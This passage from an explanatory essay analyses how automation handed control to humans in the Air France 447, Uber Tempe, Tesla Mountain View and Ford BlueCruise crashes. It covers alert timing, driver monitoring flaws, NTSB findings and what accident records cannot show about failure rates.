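| 2:10:51 | Began a stall warning that lasted 54 seconds | He kept the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet |
| About 2:11:45 | Stopped the warning because the measured speed was too low to be accepted as valid | The captain had just returned from his rest |
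| 2:14:28 | Stopped recording as the aircraft hit the sea | |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

The automation detected that its speed readings disagreed. It announced that the autopilot had disconnected, but it displayed no message that the airspeed was unreliable. The pilots got no earlier, lower-level alert and had control from the moment the disconnection warning sounded, so T_DL was effectively zero. But the aircraft had been flying level and did not need a quick manoeuvre. Holding roughly the same nose angle and thrust would have given the pilots time to work out what was wrong. The blocked probes began to give valid readings again within about a minute.

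The stall warning was a strong signal by the usual design standards, with its own sound and a voice that said "stall". Neither co-pilot mentioned it. They had little training in flying by hand at high altitude, and they may have thought the warning was false because they knew something was wrong with the instruments. BEA also noted that the flight director, a display that shows pilots where to point the nose, reappeared at times with commands that may have encouraged them to pull up.

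Later the warning became misleading. It stopped when the aircraft was flying so slowly that the computers rejected the speed readings, although the stall continued. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Raising the nose could stop it. An alert system should distinguish between a condition that has ended and one that it can no longer measure.

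The pilots also exchanged control badly. The other co-pilot briefly took priority over the controls, and the first took it back almost immediately without announcing it. The three-step exchange of controls is meant to prevent this kind of confusion. But the main failure, which came earlier, was that the crew never recognised the stall, although they had taken control promptly.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

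On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to supervise the car and intervene if necessary. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a video of the operator.

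| Time before impact | What the automation did | What the operator did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | Detected an object and classed it as a vehicle | Was looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Changed its classification several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Was still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Determined that a collision was imminent and began a one-second wait | Looked up at about this time |
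| 0.2 s | Began to slow the car and sounded an alert | |
| 0.02 s | Gave up control | Turned the steering wheel |
| 0.7 s after impact | | Braked |

The software could not classify people as pedestrians unless they were at a crossing. Each time it changed the classification, it also discarded the object's earlier movements, so it could not work out that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had added the one-second wait to stop the car from braking hard for hazards that did not exist. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

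A rough calculation shows how early the alert would have had to come. At 44 mph (about 20 metres per second), with hard braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 28 metres to stop, which is how far it travels in 1.4 seconds before it brakes. The alert must therefore sound at least

T_MR + 1.4 seconds

before the car would reach the person. For a driver who takes 2.7 seconds, the average in Zhang and colleagues' data, this is 4.1 seconds. For one who takes 4 seconds, it is 5.4. Either alert was just possible, because the car detected her at 5.6 seconds, but the automation would have had to sound it before it knew what she was.

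The handover failed at the alert. An object whose classification keeps changing is a reasonable cause to raise a concern, because it means the automation has not reliably identified what is ahead. But many such alerts would be unnecessary.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The operator had been looking at a phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB also criticised Uber for doing too little to supervise its operators or to counter the complacency that comes from watching automation that usually works. Uber relied on the operator to catch the software's mistakes, but designed the car so that the alert in this crash came only a fifth of a second before impact.

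### Tesla at Mountain View

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. The NTSB published its report in 2020.

About six seconds before the crash, Autopilot steered the car to the left, out of its lane and into the paved triangle where two roads divide. With no car ahead to follow, the car then accelerated from 62 to 71 mph towards the speed the driver had set. It gave no collision warning and did not brake. The driver, who was probably distracted by a game on his phone, neither braked nor steered. Earlier in the trip, Autopilot had reminded him to hold the wheel, but the last reminder came more than 15 minutes before the crash.

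The automation apparently did not detect a problem, so nothing triggered an alert. This case is harder for graded alerts than Tempe, where the software at least detected an object. No choice of alert levels or sounds helps if the automation misidentifies the wrong path as the right one. The only protection left is a driver who is watching the road, and the system that issued the reminders checked only whether his hands were on the wheel.

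He had also told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same place before. Like many of the drivers in Victor and colleagues' track experiment, he knew about a limitation of the system and still did not act in time.

### Two crashes with Ford BlueCruise

The most recent of these investigations concerns BlueCruise, a Ford system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways if they keep watching the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 in which 2022 Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at night without braking or steering. One person died in San Antonio, Texas, and two in Philadelphia.

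In San Antonio, the driver was probably using the navigation screen to find his way to a charging station.

| Time before impact | What the car did | What the driver did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 5 min 30 s | Twice told him to keep his hands on the wheel | Turned the wheel slightly within two seconds each time |
| Last 5 s | Held its speed at about 75 mph, judged him attentive and gave no distraction alert | Looked mostly at the central screen, and ahead for no more than 0.4 seconds in total |
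| 0 s | Hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph | Had neither braked nor steered |

If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, BlueCruise gives a visual alert, usually with a chime. It then adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or a complete stop. None of these steps began, because any glance ahead of at least 0.2 seconds reset the five-second timer. A driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance back for 0.2, watching the road 4% of the time without ever receiving an alert. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 164 metres each time the driver looked away.

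A monitor that added up glances away from the road could have detected this driver's inattention, since he looked ahead for at most 8% of the last five seconds. The NTSB recommends this change. But the gaze recording covers only those five seconds, so it doesn't show how long he had been driving this way or whether a cumulative limit would have triggered an alert in time.

The car's other protections were also limited against stopped vehicles at high speed. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down above 65 mph for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. At long distances a sign or a bridge can register as a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind. But hands-free driving was available up to 80 mph, and the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit. Automatic emergency braking was switched on, but Ford told NTSB that it would not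 expect such systems to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to act at that speed at night. The driver was therefore the main protection against a stopped car between 65 and 80 mph, and the display did not indicate this.

It isn't clear whether the car detected the Honda or sounded a collision warning. The computer that should have recorded this stored nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power.

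In Philadelphia, the driver was going 72 mph through roadworks with a limit of 45. The NTSB concluded that alcohol had impaired her, perhaps along with cannabis, and that she was probably using her phone. BlueCruise could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight, so she could have used the phone without setting off an alert. Her speed also left much less room to recover. Braking hard at 7 m/s², a car needs about 75 metres to stop from 72 mph and 29 metres from 45. Because so many things went wrong at once, this crash is weaker evidence than the San Antonio crash about what a better alert would have achieved.

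In both crashes, a car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stationary vehicle moments before the impact, much as in Victor and colleagues' track experiment. The San Antonio driver had responded quickly to alerts earlier in the trip, which suggests that he was able to respond when alerted, but the car's driver monitor issued no alert in the last five seconds before the crash.

### What regulators required

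The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but cannot impose rules on carmakers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can, and since 2021 it has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. After a NHTSA investigation of Autopilot, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen their checks on the driver.

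After the BlueCruise crashes, NTSB asked NHTSA to make three things compulsory in new cars with this kind of automation:

- driver monitoring that can keep disengagement and misuse to a minimum
- a record of alerts, system faults and whether the automation was on
- automatic notification of the manufacturer after a serious crash.

It asked Ford to detect accumulated short distractions, to recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight, and to prevent drivers from using BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off. It also wanted tighter limits on speeding, since drivers could set Ford's speed assistance up to 20 mph above the speed limit and could use BlueCruise without speed assistance.

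The recommendations NTSB published in March 2026 were only requests. Ford replied, according to the US television station KTVZ, that it would seriously consider them and that NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That is compatible with NTSB's criticism, because a timer that resets after 0.2 seconds was working as Ford designed it. A recent federal safety standard already sets performance requirements for collision avoidance in situations like these two crashes, but it covers the car's braking and does not regulate driver monitoring.

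### The failed steps, and what accidents cannot show

| Accident | What the operator was told | Step that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Viking Sky, 2019 | Oil was low, repeatedly, from 37 hours before the blackout | Understanding: the crew did not trust the alerts or know how much oil was needed |
| Air France 447, 2009 | The autopilot had disconnected, and then that the aircraft was stalling | Understanding: the crew never recognised the stall |
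| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Nothing until 0.2 seconds before impact | Alert: too late to use |
| Tesla, Mountain View, 2018 | Nothing in the last seconds | Alert: the automation did not recognise its own mistake |
| Ford, San Antonio, 2024 | Nothing about his distraction in the last five seconds | Alert: brief glances ahead kept resetting the timer |
| Ford, Philadelphia, 2024 | Probably nothing about her phone | Alert: the monitor could not tell a phone from the road |

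In the road crashes the handover failed at the alert, while the crews of the ship and the aircraft received plenty of alerts and did not use them. Six accidents can't show that cars need more alerts or that ships and aircraft need fewer or clearer ones, especially as these six are well known partly because each illustrates a particular failure. Choosing other accidents would give a different table. For example, the cruise ship Queen Mary 2 would fit beside the Viking Sky. In 2010 its duty engineer was accepting about one alert a minute when a series of them pointed to trouble in the propulsion system. Nobody acted on them, and 36 minutes later an explosion left the ship without propulsion for nearly an hour. The ship was in open sea, so it drifted safely and the accident attracted far less attention.

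Nor can accidents give a failure rate, which is

failed handovers / all handovers

because investigators see only part of the top line and almost none of the bottom one. If there were 5 failures among 5,000 handovers, the rate would be 1 in 1,000. Among 5 million, it would be 1 in a million. The accident reports would read the same in both cases.

The count of failures is incomplete. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when one of its staff saw the driver's post on an internet forum. A failed handover that ends in a near miss may leave no public record.

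Hindsight also makes the operators' response hard to judge. An investigator who knows that the Viking Sky ran short of oil can pick out four alerts from about 200. The engineers on watch had to judge each alert as it came, and on earlier voyages they had seen many like it pass without harm. To find out how unreasonable their response was, an investigator would have to count how often the same alert had sounded without harm on the ship and its sister vessels.

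A company that runs a remote operations centre could collect the missing figures from its first day by logging every takeover request, including the successful ones, with the time available, the time the operator took and whether the fallback started. Even a log with no failures would put an upper limit on the failure rate under similar conditions, which accident reports cannot do, however many there are.
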